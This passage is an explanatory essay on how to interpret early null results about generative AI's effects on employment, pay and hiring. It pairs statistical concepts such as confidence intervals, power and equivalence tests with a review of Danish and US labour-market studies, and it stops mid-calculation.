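# What early null results about AI's impact on society can and cannot rule out

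## What does it take for a null result to rule something out?

Generative AI is software, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text, images or computer code on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers soon began measuring its effects on jobs, pay, elections and wellbeing. Many early studies found little effect. For example, Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that most studies comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI have found no clear relative decline in employment in the more exposed ones.

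A null result is a finding that is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Some readers take early null results as reassurance that AI is changing society less than people feared, while others dismiss them as premature. Either reading may be right about a particular study, depending on how large an effect that study could have missed.

### Three different claims

A study's failure to detect an effect doesn't by itself show that the effect in the world is small. That conclusion needs evidence against large effects. No sample can show that there is no effect at all because, as *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) points out, no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the entire population.

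Researchers often conflate these claims in published work. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) collected 279 null claims from the abstracts of five leading economics journals. More than 72% were statements that a relationship was absent or negligible, with no qualification about significance, size or lack of evidence.

The rest of the statistics can be explained with one invented example. Researchers measure how much employment has changed in occupations where AI can do much of the work, relative to occupations where it can do little. A 1-point fall means that employment is 1% lower than it would have been without AI. They estimate an effect of zero, with a standard error of 1 point. This means that if they repeated the study many times with fresh samples, their estimates would vary around the true effect by chance alone, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

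### What the interval excludes

A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated level, usually 95%. Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, a note on null results in finance, describes it as a list of survivors, the values that remain after every candidate has been tested. At the 95% level, a candidate is rejected if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. In the example, the estimate is zero and the standard error is 1 point, so a true fall of 3 points is rejected, but a fall or rise of 1 point is not. The interval runs from about minus 2 to plus 2 points. Across many studies, intervals built this way would contain the true effect 95% of the time, provided that the assumptions behind the standard error hold.

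So this null rules out a fall of 3 points and leaves a fall of 1 point open. Whether that is useful depends on how large a fall has to be to matter. Tan calls a null "bounded" if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter in practice, and "vacuous" if it includes such effects as well as zero. An interval can also exclude effects that matter in one direction but not the other. In one of Tan's illustrations, the interval runs from -0.018 to +0.034 and the smallest effect that matters is 0.02. The data exclude meaningful harm but leave a meaningful benefit open, so "no effect" would be a poor summary.

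Equivalence testing turns the same comparison into a formal test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the common version, which uses two one-sided tests. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect they would care about, and test whether the data reject an effect that large in each direction. At the 5% level, they can do this by checking whether the 90% interval lies wholly inside the margin. In the example, the 90% interval is plus or minus 1.64 points. With a margin of 2 points, the researchers can conclude that any effect is negligible. With a margin of 1 point, the result is what Lakens calls undetermined, because the researchers can't rule out either a zero effect or one as large as the margin.

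Somebody has to choose the margin, and they can choose it to suit themselves. In medicine, patients can supply it. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that people with lower back pain start to feel "slightly better" at a difference of about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. Employment has no such natural threshold, and a 1% fall may matter much more to a trade union than to a central bank. But Tan points out that anyone who reads "not significant" as "no effect" has also chosen a margin, namely wherever the interval happens to end, without telling the reader. Fitzgerald suggests asking independent experts or affected parties to set the margin. Where theory gives no guidance, Lakens falls back on the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. That is practical for a psychology laboratory but less attractive for public policy, because what counts as negligible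 would then depend on the study's budget.

Fitzgerald reproduced the estimates behind 135 of the null claims and tested them against conventional benchmarks for a small effect, a margin he considers lenient. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed these tests.

### What the study could have missed

The interval shows which effect sizes the data exclude, while statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In the example, an estimate counts as significant only if it is more than 1.96 points from zero. If employment had really fallen by 1 point, the estimates from repeated studies would centre on -1. Only about 17% of them would pass that threshold, and the other 83% would be null results despite the real fall in employment.

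The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. In a bell curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. So for 80% power, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above the 1.96 threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* gives a figure of 2.83. In the example, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points. To reduce it to 1 point, the researchers would need a standard error of about 0.36. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, they would need roughly eight times as many observations.

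As MDRC explains, a study can detect true effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect, though less often, because an estimate about 70% as large is already statistically significant. The minimum detectable effect is also not the largest effect that a null result leaves open, because that depends on the estimate as well. If the estimate had been a fall of 1.5 points, the result would still have been null, but a 3-point fall would have remained possible, because the interval would have run from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about half a point.

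It is a mistake to calculate a finished study's power by treating the estimated effect as the true one. *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad*, a post from the World Bank's Development Impact, simulates 10,000 experiments, each with a true power of about 80%. In the runs that gave a null, the power calculated this way averaged only 30%. The calculation merely restates the p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. The post recommends reporting 2.8 times the standard error instead, because that figure hardly depends on the size of the estimate.

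A power of 17% is close to normal in empirical economics. Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos surveyed 159 areas of the field in *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (2017) and estimated median power at 18% or less. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Department of Uh-Oh, economic research edition* (2024) gives a median of 7% for 31 leading journals.

### How far a null should move a belief

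Power also determines how much a reader should learn from a null. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that AI has cut employment by 1 point and that it has had no effect. If the fall is real, the example study gives a null 83% of the time. If there is no effect, it gives one 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief in the 1-point fall after a null is

0.5 × 0.83 / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.47.

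The null result lowers the reader's belief only from 50% to 47%. If the study had had 80% power to detect a 1-point fall, the chance of missing a real fall of that size would have been 0.20 instead of 0.83, and the reader's belief would have dropped to about 17%.

This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant. A reader who also sees the estimate and its standard error can draw a more precise conclusion, because an estimate of exactly zero is stronger evidence for no effect than non-significance alone. The table gives both versions for the example study. Each starts from a 50% chance of a fall of the stated size and a 50% chance of no effect.

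| True fall in employment | Chance that the study detects it | Belief after hearing "not significant" | Belief after seeing an estimate of 0 with standard error 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8% | 49% | 47% |
| 1 point | 17% | 47% | 38% |
| 2 points | 52% | 34% | 12% |
| 2.8 points | 80% | 17% | 2% |
| 4 points | 98% | 2% | below 0.1% |

The lower rows matter as much as the upper ones. The same null result is close to decisive against a 4-point fall, even though it provides almost no evidence about a half-point fall.

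In *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics* (2020), the economist Alberto Abadie argues that null results are often more informative than significant ones, although journals tend to favor significant results. Unexpected results change beliefs more than expected ones, so a null changes beliefs more than a significant result would whenever people had judged significance more likely than not. The size of the change in belief after a null equals the size of the change after a significant result, multiplied by the ratio of the prior chance of significance to the prior chance of a null.

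The reader with the even split did not meet that condition, because the prior chance of significance was only 11%, halfway between 5% and 17%. A significant result would have raised the belief in a 1-point fall by 27 points, to 77%, while the null lowered it by about 3. Yet Abadie gives a case with the same 17% power in which the null is by far the more informative outcome, because the reader considers a wide spread of effects plausible, with a standard deviation ten times the standard error. Power is 17% at the centre of that spread, but the chance of a significant result over the whole of it is 85%, so a null rules out most of the effects the reader had thought plausible.

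Abadie argues that a null result is more informative than a significant one when people have little reason to believe in an effect of exactly zero and the study has decent power against the effects they consider plausible. He argues that both conditions are common in economics. In his calibration from 18 laboratory experiments, the chance of significance was 56%, which made a null only about 29% more informative than a significant result, and he concedes that using published experiments may have inflated the figure. He also notes that the label "significant" adds nothing once the reader has the estimate and its precision.

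A null result with a standard error of 1 point is strong evidence against a forecast that AI would reduce employment by 10 points by the date of the study, but only weak evidence against a forecast of a 1-point fall.

### Averages and subgroups

The limits discussed so far apply to averages, and part of a group can lose much more than the average. If the data rule out an average fall in employment of more than 2%, a tenth of the group could still have lost 20% of its jobs while the rest lost none, since a tenth of 20% is 2%. If some of the others gained jobs, that tenth could have lost even more.

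In *What Mean Impacts Miss*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006) studied a Connecticut welfare reform that had randomly assigned people to the old or new rules. Its effects differed widely across the distribution, as economic theory had predicted, but the averages hid most of this variation. Looking separately at high-school dropouts and other women revealed little more of it, so the choice of subgroups matters.

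Estimates for smaller groups are also noisier. If the standard error for the whole sample is 1 point, it is about 3.2 points for a tenth of it. A 20% fall in that tenth would still be clear to anyone who examined it separately. A test would miss a 5% fall about two times in three, and a fall of that size would lower the overall average by only half a point. Differences between groups are even harder to detect. The difference between two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the overall effect, as Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. If the difference is also half as large as the overall effect, which he thinks is a reasonable guess, detecting it equally well takes sixteen times the sample. Searching through many subgroups also risks false alarms,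 because ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one about 40% of the time when there are no real effects.

### The comparison behind the estimate

Nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI, so researchers have to estimate it, most often with difference-in-differences. This method compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. If unemployment rises from 3.0% to 3.4% among affected workers and from 4.0% to 4.3% among the rest, the estimated effect is 0.1 percentage points. The groups may start at different levels, but the method requires that they would have changed by the same amount without AI.

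As Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) stress in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, nobody can test that assumption directly. The usual substitute is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis on a period when there was no effect to find. In their example, teenage employment in counties whose states raised the minimum wage in 2007 fell by about 2.8% relative to counties in states that did not. But the same comparison for 2006, before the rise, showed a fall of 3.9%, so the two groups were already drifting apart. Passing a placebo test is encouraging but not proof, because trends can run in parallel for years and then diverge. A null result is as vulnerable to such drift as any other, since a real fall of 2 points and an unrelated rise of 2 points add up to zero. The standard error would not reveal this, because it measures chance variation, not bias.

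Researchers studying AI must also decide who belongs in the affected group. Most use exposure, a score for how far AI could perform, or has been observed performing, an occupation's tasks. One widely used measure gives a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. Exposure can differ greatly from adoption, which is the actual use of AI by a worker, firm or person. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in 2026 that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while observed use of Claude covered 33%. Meng and Chen caution that even observed coverage does not measure hours of use.

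Studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI can miss effects on AI users, because not every exposed worker uses it. If half the workers in an exposed occupation use AI, and it affects only them, a 2-point effect on users becomes a 1-point effect on the occupation, which the example study would usually miss. Spillovers, meaning effects of AI on the comparison group, can also shrink the estimate. If AI eliminates 2% of jobs in exposed occupations and 1% in the comparison group, difference-in-differences gives a fall of only 1 point.

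### Four questions for any null result

Massenkoff and McCrory's main finding is a null result. They found no significant change since ChatGPT's release in the unemployment gap between the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none.

- How precise is the estimate? Anthropic gives about 1 percentage point as the rise in relative unemployment that the comparison could detect. From a base of 3%, a doubling to 6% would show. A rise to 3.5% might well not.
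- Compared with whom? The comparison group consists of workers such as cooks, mechanics and lifeguards. The exposed group earned 47% more on average before ChatGPT and had far more graduate degrees, so the result depends on two very different groups responding alike to everything except AI.
- Over what period? The estimate averages over all the months since late 2022. An effect that began only in the last quarter of that period would have to be four times as large to move the average as much as one present from the start.
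- On which indicator? Unemployment counts people who are looking for work. A young person who fails to get a first job and goes back to university does not appear in it.

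## What have the early studies of work found, and on which indicators?

Researchers have found large effects near the start of the chain of events through which AI could affect unemployment, and mostly null results at the end. For unemployment to change, workers first have to use AI, and it has to save them time or improve their work. That has to lead to more or better output, and employers then have to change pay, hiring or staff numbers in response.

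### Use and time saved

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly survey that asks US adults aged 18 to 64 how much they use generative AI at work and how much time it saves them. Between late 2024 and early 2026, the share of work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share they reported saving rose from 1.4% to 2.2%. A saving of 2.2% is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results, and its FRED Blog describes an upward trend in use, hours and savings. FRED's quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* rose from 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later, with a small dip in between.

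These figures are rough. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* also estimates that workers used AI in 1.3% to 5.4% of all work hours in November 2024. The range is wide because the estimate combines answers about how intensively people used AI with answers about the days and hours they worked. The savings are based on workers' own judgment, which may be wrong.

Experiments on particular tasks have found much larger gains. In a call centre, an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less skilled agents, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Yet Danish chatbot users in 11 occupations reported saving only 2.8% of their work hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025)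 say the results differ because experimenters have concentrated on the occupations with the most to gain, and because many workers elsewhere lack the employer support that experiments provide.

### From writing code to releasing software

In software development, a large effect can shrink before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared users of AI tools with similar developers. They counted commits, the code changes a programmer saves. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

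The effect on finished software was much smaller. MIT Sloan reports that developers using AI had 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that human work, which AI has sped up much less, holds back the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero the two would be useful only in fixed proportions. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. If coding and the remaining human work carry equal weight, then

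output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent of −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, while the human work stays the same. Output then rises by about 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for this illustration, so the result is not an estimate for real software firms. But it shows how a near-tripling of one activity can be compatible with a modest rise in output. A researcher who measured only commits would find an enormous effect of AI, while one who measured only app usage would find none.

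### What firms report

Managers mostly report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. According to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) found that many firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia had adopted generative AI, but few perceived much effect on employment or productivity. SIEPR notes that 80% of executives in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey said AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. In US Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. The number of jobs gained and lost may still not balance, because one large employer can cut more jobs than many small ones add.

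*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which about 27% of firms using AI said they had used it to replace tasks that workers did. Replacing tasks need not reduce employment if the firm grows. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI substituted strongly for labour at the level of tasks but had only modest effects on overall employment, because firms that adopted AI became more productive and needed more labour for other work.

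Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the role of AI, especially when they announce layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 55,000 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all the cuts it recorded. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that analysts at Oxford Economics suspected some firms of using AI to make ordinary layoffs look like good news. Similarly, the economist Jed Kolko writes in an essay for Brookings, a US research institution, that it sounds better for a chief executive to blame AI for layoffs than to admit hiring too many people after the pandemic.

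If executives tend to overstate AI's effects, their reports of no effect are somewhat more credible. But executives may still overlook jobs they never advertised. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say AI's influence is easier to see in merged roles and avoided hiring.

### The Danish study

The most detailed null result on pay and hours comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard observed who had adopted AI instead of inferring adoption from workers' occupations. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time on at least one task: software developers, IT and customer support staff, marketing and HR specialists, teachers, journalists, lawyers and other legal staff, accountants, financial advisers and office clerks.

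The researchers and Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited 115,000 workers to complete a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 gave complete answers each time, and the 2024 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation, which also cover people who later left the workplace.

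By then chatbots were common in these occupations. About 43% of employers encouraged their use and 6% prohibited it. Among workers whose employers offered no encouragement, training or in-house chatbot, 41% had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Among those whose employers offered all three, 93% had used one at work and 28% used one daily.

Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare changes from before to after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared workers who used chatbots with workers in the same occupation who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not. A simple comparison of pay would have been misleading because the pay gaps between users and non-users existed before ChatGPT. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, and users without such encouragement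 earned about 4% more than the same non-users.

The comparison over time gave estimates close to zero for earnings, hours and hourly wages. The May 2025 version of the study followed outcomes to June 2024 and excluded average effects larger than 1%. The March 2026 version follows them to December 2024 and excludes only average effects larger than 2%, or 3% when the researchers estimate each month separately. The 2% figure comes from estimates that allow for a separate pay trend among users, because their earnings were already growing slightly faster before chatbots arrived.

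The researchers also found no significant change in earnings among the people most likely to show one: daily users, people who had adopted chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's release, and those who reported saving more than an hour a day. They found no significant change in any of the 11 occupations either, but estimates for single occupations are much less precise. In the 2025 version, those estimates generally excluded only changes greater than 6%.

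Two other figures from the 2025 version make a null result on pay less surprising. Users reported saving 2.8% of their hours, and the researchers estimated that workers received only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains as higher earnings. Multiplying these gives a rise in pay of about 0.1% to 0.2%. The newer study's 2% bound is at least ten times as large, so the study could easily have missed a gain that small. The study provides much stronger evidence against claims that chatbots had already made their users substantially richer or poorer.

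Workers' tasks changed more than their pay. Among chatbot users whose employers had taken no initiative on chatbots, 8% reported entirely new tasks, compared with roughly 17% where employers actively promoted them. Marketing professionals described prompting AI to produce advertising copy, while legal professionals described writing rules for its use. About 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to students' AI use.

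Chatbot users also changed occupation more often. By December 2024, the time they worked in their most recent occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. Earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few users switched to move the average. It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Chatbots may have helped people enter new occupations, or people new to an occupation may have found chatbots especially useful. Humlum and Vestergaard note that users and non-users had similar rates of switching before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that users were already more prone to switch. The finding also shows that the data and method could detect some differences.

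Their result for early-career workers has attracted interest because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) has reported falling employment among young Americans in exposed occupations. Denmark had a similar decline, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Their interval excludes an effect larger than a third of a percentage point on the share of early-career workers at those workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, they calculate that adoption could have reduced the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 percentage points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, from a base of about 8%.

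This maximum is nearly a quarter of the decline, though Humlum and Vestergaard call it "at most a small fraction". The calculation also leaves out employers who stopped hiring in anticipation of AI without adopting it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such behaviour would push their estimates towards zero.

Comparing users with non-users cannot reveal an effect that changes both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such an effect and found little sign of it. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. These answers are useful but not decisive, because people may not know why an employer gave them a smaller raise.

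### The US results on jobs and unemployment

Several of the best-known US null results come from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Because these results share a data source, they are not independent confirmations of one another, though the studies use the data to measure different things.

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. A common way to summarise changes in the mix is to add up the absolute changes in every occupation's share and divide by two. This index gives the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If an occupation with 2% of workers lost a tenth of its jobs and those workers moved to other occupations, the index would rise by 0.2 percentage points, while a collapse across office work would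 raise it much more.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by researchers at the Budget Lab, covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than in similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had remained steady, and unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. The researchers write that their method might miss small, early effects but would clearly show widespread disruption.

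Updates in 2026 have not changed this picture much. Rogelberg reports that early in the year, the Budget Lab again found no marked acceleration in how the occupational mix was changing and no increase in how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed. Martha Gimbel, the Budget Lab's executive director, said she would expect a major effect of AI to appear in those two indicators. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October 14 analysis found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

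Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, divided occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI. From 2022 to the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. They also looked for other signs of displacement. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force at a higher rate or moving more often into less exposed occupations, and employment was growing in the industries with the most exposed workers.

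SIEPR has since extended the unemployment comparison into 2026 using the same method. Unemployment has now risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 for the most exposed group and 0.85 points for the least exposed. On its face this is still a null result, since exposed workers have seen no faster a rise. But the gap between the two increases has shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08. If the two sets of figures are comparable, unemployment has risen by about half a point among the most exposed workers since early 2025 and fallen slightly among the least exposed. Survey noise or data revisions could explain some of this shift, and AI need not be the cause, but the 2025 figures no longer describe the current trend.

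Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison for Anthropic comes closer to measuring actual use. Their exposure score counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gives full weight to uses that automate the task and half weight to uses that assist a person. They chose unemployment as their main indicator because an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one, whereas a fall in vacancies in one occupation may be offset by a rise in another. Their null result, described in the previous section, is for unemployment.

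### Hiring can fall without raising unemployment

When the same researchers measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs, however, they found a decline in exposed occupations. In occupations with no observed exposure, about 2% of young workers found a job each month, and this rate stayed stable. From 2024, the rate of entry into the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, young people's rate of finding jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. This result was only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such fall.

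Slower hiring can leave the unemployment rate of exposed occupations unchanged because the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job. A new computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer therefore does not count as an unemployed programmer. Others stay in jobs they would have left, take different work or return to education. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that these possibilities also complicate their hiring result, because a young person who does not enter an exposed occupation is not necessarily worse off.

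Avoided hiring could add up to a large number of jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mainly because employers did not hire people they otherwise would have. The estimate assumes that this trend would have continued, but it might not have, even without AI.

Two papers from September 2026 give different answers about recent graduates, the group that should be most affected if employers avoid hiring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in their unemployment from June to August 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Because unemployment leaves out people who have stopped searching, the paper also added graduates who said they wanted a job. This raised the rate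 by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in summer 2026.

The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), by contrast, compares graduates by field of study. Those from the most AI-exposed fields had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Both results may be correct. If the most exposed fields accounted for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment would lower the average for all graduates by only 1 point. Earnings can also show a loss that the unemployment rate does not, because a graduate who takes a worse job is still employed.

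### Pay and hours can be slow to respond

Pay also has limitations as an indicator. Most workers in the Danish study negotiate with their employers once a year, so those who adopted chatbots early in 2023 had perhaps two opportunities for a raise before the data ended. Teachers had even less room to negotiate because collective agreements set their pay centrally. Humlum and Vestergaard see annual negotiations as a strength of their setting because employers can adjust pay regularly. They also found null results in software development and marketing, where pay is more flexible. Individual earnings varied a great deal in the same period, so rigid pay cannot fully explain the null results.

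Recorded hours can miss time savings because an employee who finishes a report an hour early usually stays at work and does something else. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. In most of these cases, recorded hours would not change even if AI had saved a great deal of time. A null result on hours is evidence about how many hours of work employers pay for, but it cannot show whether people get more done in that time.

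### Exposure scores disagree

Most US studies also depend on an exposure score, and researchers build these scores in different ways. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main score predates ChatGPT. Its creators surveyed about 2,000 online workers on how various applications of AI related to human abilities, then calculated how much each occupation relied on those abilities. Another score is the task-by-task speed rating described in the previous section. A third compares the wording of job descriptions with that of AI patents. None of these methods establishes whether AI will replace a worker or make that worker more valuable.

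The choice of exposure score can change the result. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main result was null, and they found broadly similar trends when they repeated the analysis with five scores. But with two of them, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points relative to everyone else between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. These differences were statistically detectable, although the researchers considered them small. Both scores were based on a language model's judgments of which tasks AI could perform.

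Exposure also predicts use imperfectly. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers about their use of AI on detailed tasks. In 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers used it, so even a comparison group of less exposed occupations is likely to contain AI users. Exposure scores explained only about half of the variation in adoption across workers, partly because some people use AI for more tasks than colleagues who do similar work. In the Brookings essay, Kolko notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use.

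Kolko warns of a broader "streetlamp bias", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Researchers have good data on employment, unemployment and existing occupations, so they study those first. They know less about occupations that AI might create, how it affects people's willingness to work, and how painful it is to move between jobs. Existing data might miss harm to people who never get hired, but also new work that has no occupational code yet. Kolko is equally cautious about alarming results, and considers it premature to claim that AI has already harmed particular groups of workers.

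The table lists the main results in the order of the chain. A dash in the last column means the result is not a null or has no bound reported here.

| Study | Indicator | Period | Result | Stated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, from FRED | Share of all US work hours saved | Early 2025 to early 2026 | Rose from 1.6% to 2.2% | – |
| Demirer and colleagues | Coding activity and software releases | Three generations of AI coding tools | Up to 180% more commits, 30% more releases | – |
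| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and recorded hours of chatbot users | To December 2024 | No significant change | Excludes average effects above 2% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Early-career share of staff where employers encourage chatbots | To December 2024 | No significant change | Excludes effects above a third of a percentage point |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Job finding in exposed occupations, ages 22–25 | Since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2022 | 14% lower, barely significant | – |
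| Budget Lab | Occupational mix | November 2022 to 2026 | No clear acceleration linked to AI | – |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Unemployment in the most and least exposed fifths | 2022 to early 2025 | Up 0.30 and 0.94 points | – |
| SIEPR | The same comparison, extended | 2022 to 2026 | Up 0.77 and 0.85 points | – |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Unemployment gap between the most exposed and unexposed workers | Late 2022 to early 2026 | No significant change | Could detect about 1 percentage point |
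| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment of recent graduates | Summer 2026, compared with earlier summers | No significant rise | – |

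## How much job loss could those studies have missed?

Most of the US null results on jobs are reported without a bound, so readers can't tell how many jobs could have disappeared without producing a significant result. Meng and Chen calculated this for two similar comparisons of occupations by exposure to AI, one by the Budget Lab and the other by Bharat Chandar of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The data in both are compatible with a loss of nearly 5% of jobs in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

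### A yardstick for job loss

Whether 5% is a lot depends on how much people use AI. If AI saves hardly any work, it can't have made many workers unnecessary. Meng and Chen therefore compare the null results with a benchmark they call full conversion, in which employment falls by the same percentage as the hours AI saves. For example, if AI saves a team of 50 people 2% of their hours, it saves one person's work, and under full conversion the team shrinks to 49.

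Job losses could be smaller than full conversion implies, because employers can also use the saved time to get more done. Most Danish chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Losses could also be larger, because an employer who expects AI to improve may cut more jobs than AI can replace today.

The inputs come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey. Dividing the hours workers reported saving by the hours they used AI gives 0.36 hours saved per hour of use for the dates of the Budget Lab comparison, and 0.35 for the dates of Chandar's.

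### The model

Meng and Chen assume that employment in each occupation responds to AI as follows:

change in log employment = −q × D × exposure.

- Exposure is Anthropic's score for observed use of Claude, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- D converts that score into working time, so D × exposure is the share of the occupation's work time done with AI. Meng and Chen calculate D by dividing the national share of work hours done with AI by average exposure. It is 0.46 for the Budget Lab comparison, which runs to early 2026, and 0.36 for Chandar's, which ends a year earlier, when people used AI less.
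- q is the fall in log employment for each unit of AI time. At zero, AI has no effect on employment. Under full conversion, q equals the time saved per hour of AI use, which is 0.36 or 0.35.

Small changes in logs are close to percentage changes. A change of −0.05 is a fall of 4.9%, because e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.951.

With D at 0.46, workers in an occupation with an exposure of 0.5 do 23% of their work with AI. Under full conversion, log employment in that occupation changes by −0.36 × 0.23, or about −0.083, so employment falls by 8%. Employment in an occupation with no exposure does not change. Meng and Chen apply the formula to every occupation, add up employment in the more and less exposed groups, and look for the largest q consistent with the confidence interval.

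### What the intervals allow

Meng and Chen re-estimated both comparisons using the Current Population Survey. In the Budget Lab comparison, employment in exposed occupations rose by 0.013 log points relative to less exposed ones, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.076. The largest q this interval allows is 0.39. Full conversion requires a q of only 0.36, so the data do not exclude it. In Chandar's comparison, the estimate is 0.006, with an interval from −0.049 to +0.063. The largest q allowed is 0.45 and full conversion requires 0.35, so the data do not exclude it here either.

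These bounds can be turned back into jobs. In Chandar's comparison, average exposure differs by 0.31 between the two groups, so full conversion would change their relative employment by roughly

−0.35 × 0.36 × 0.31 ≈ −0.039,

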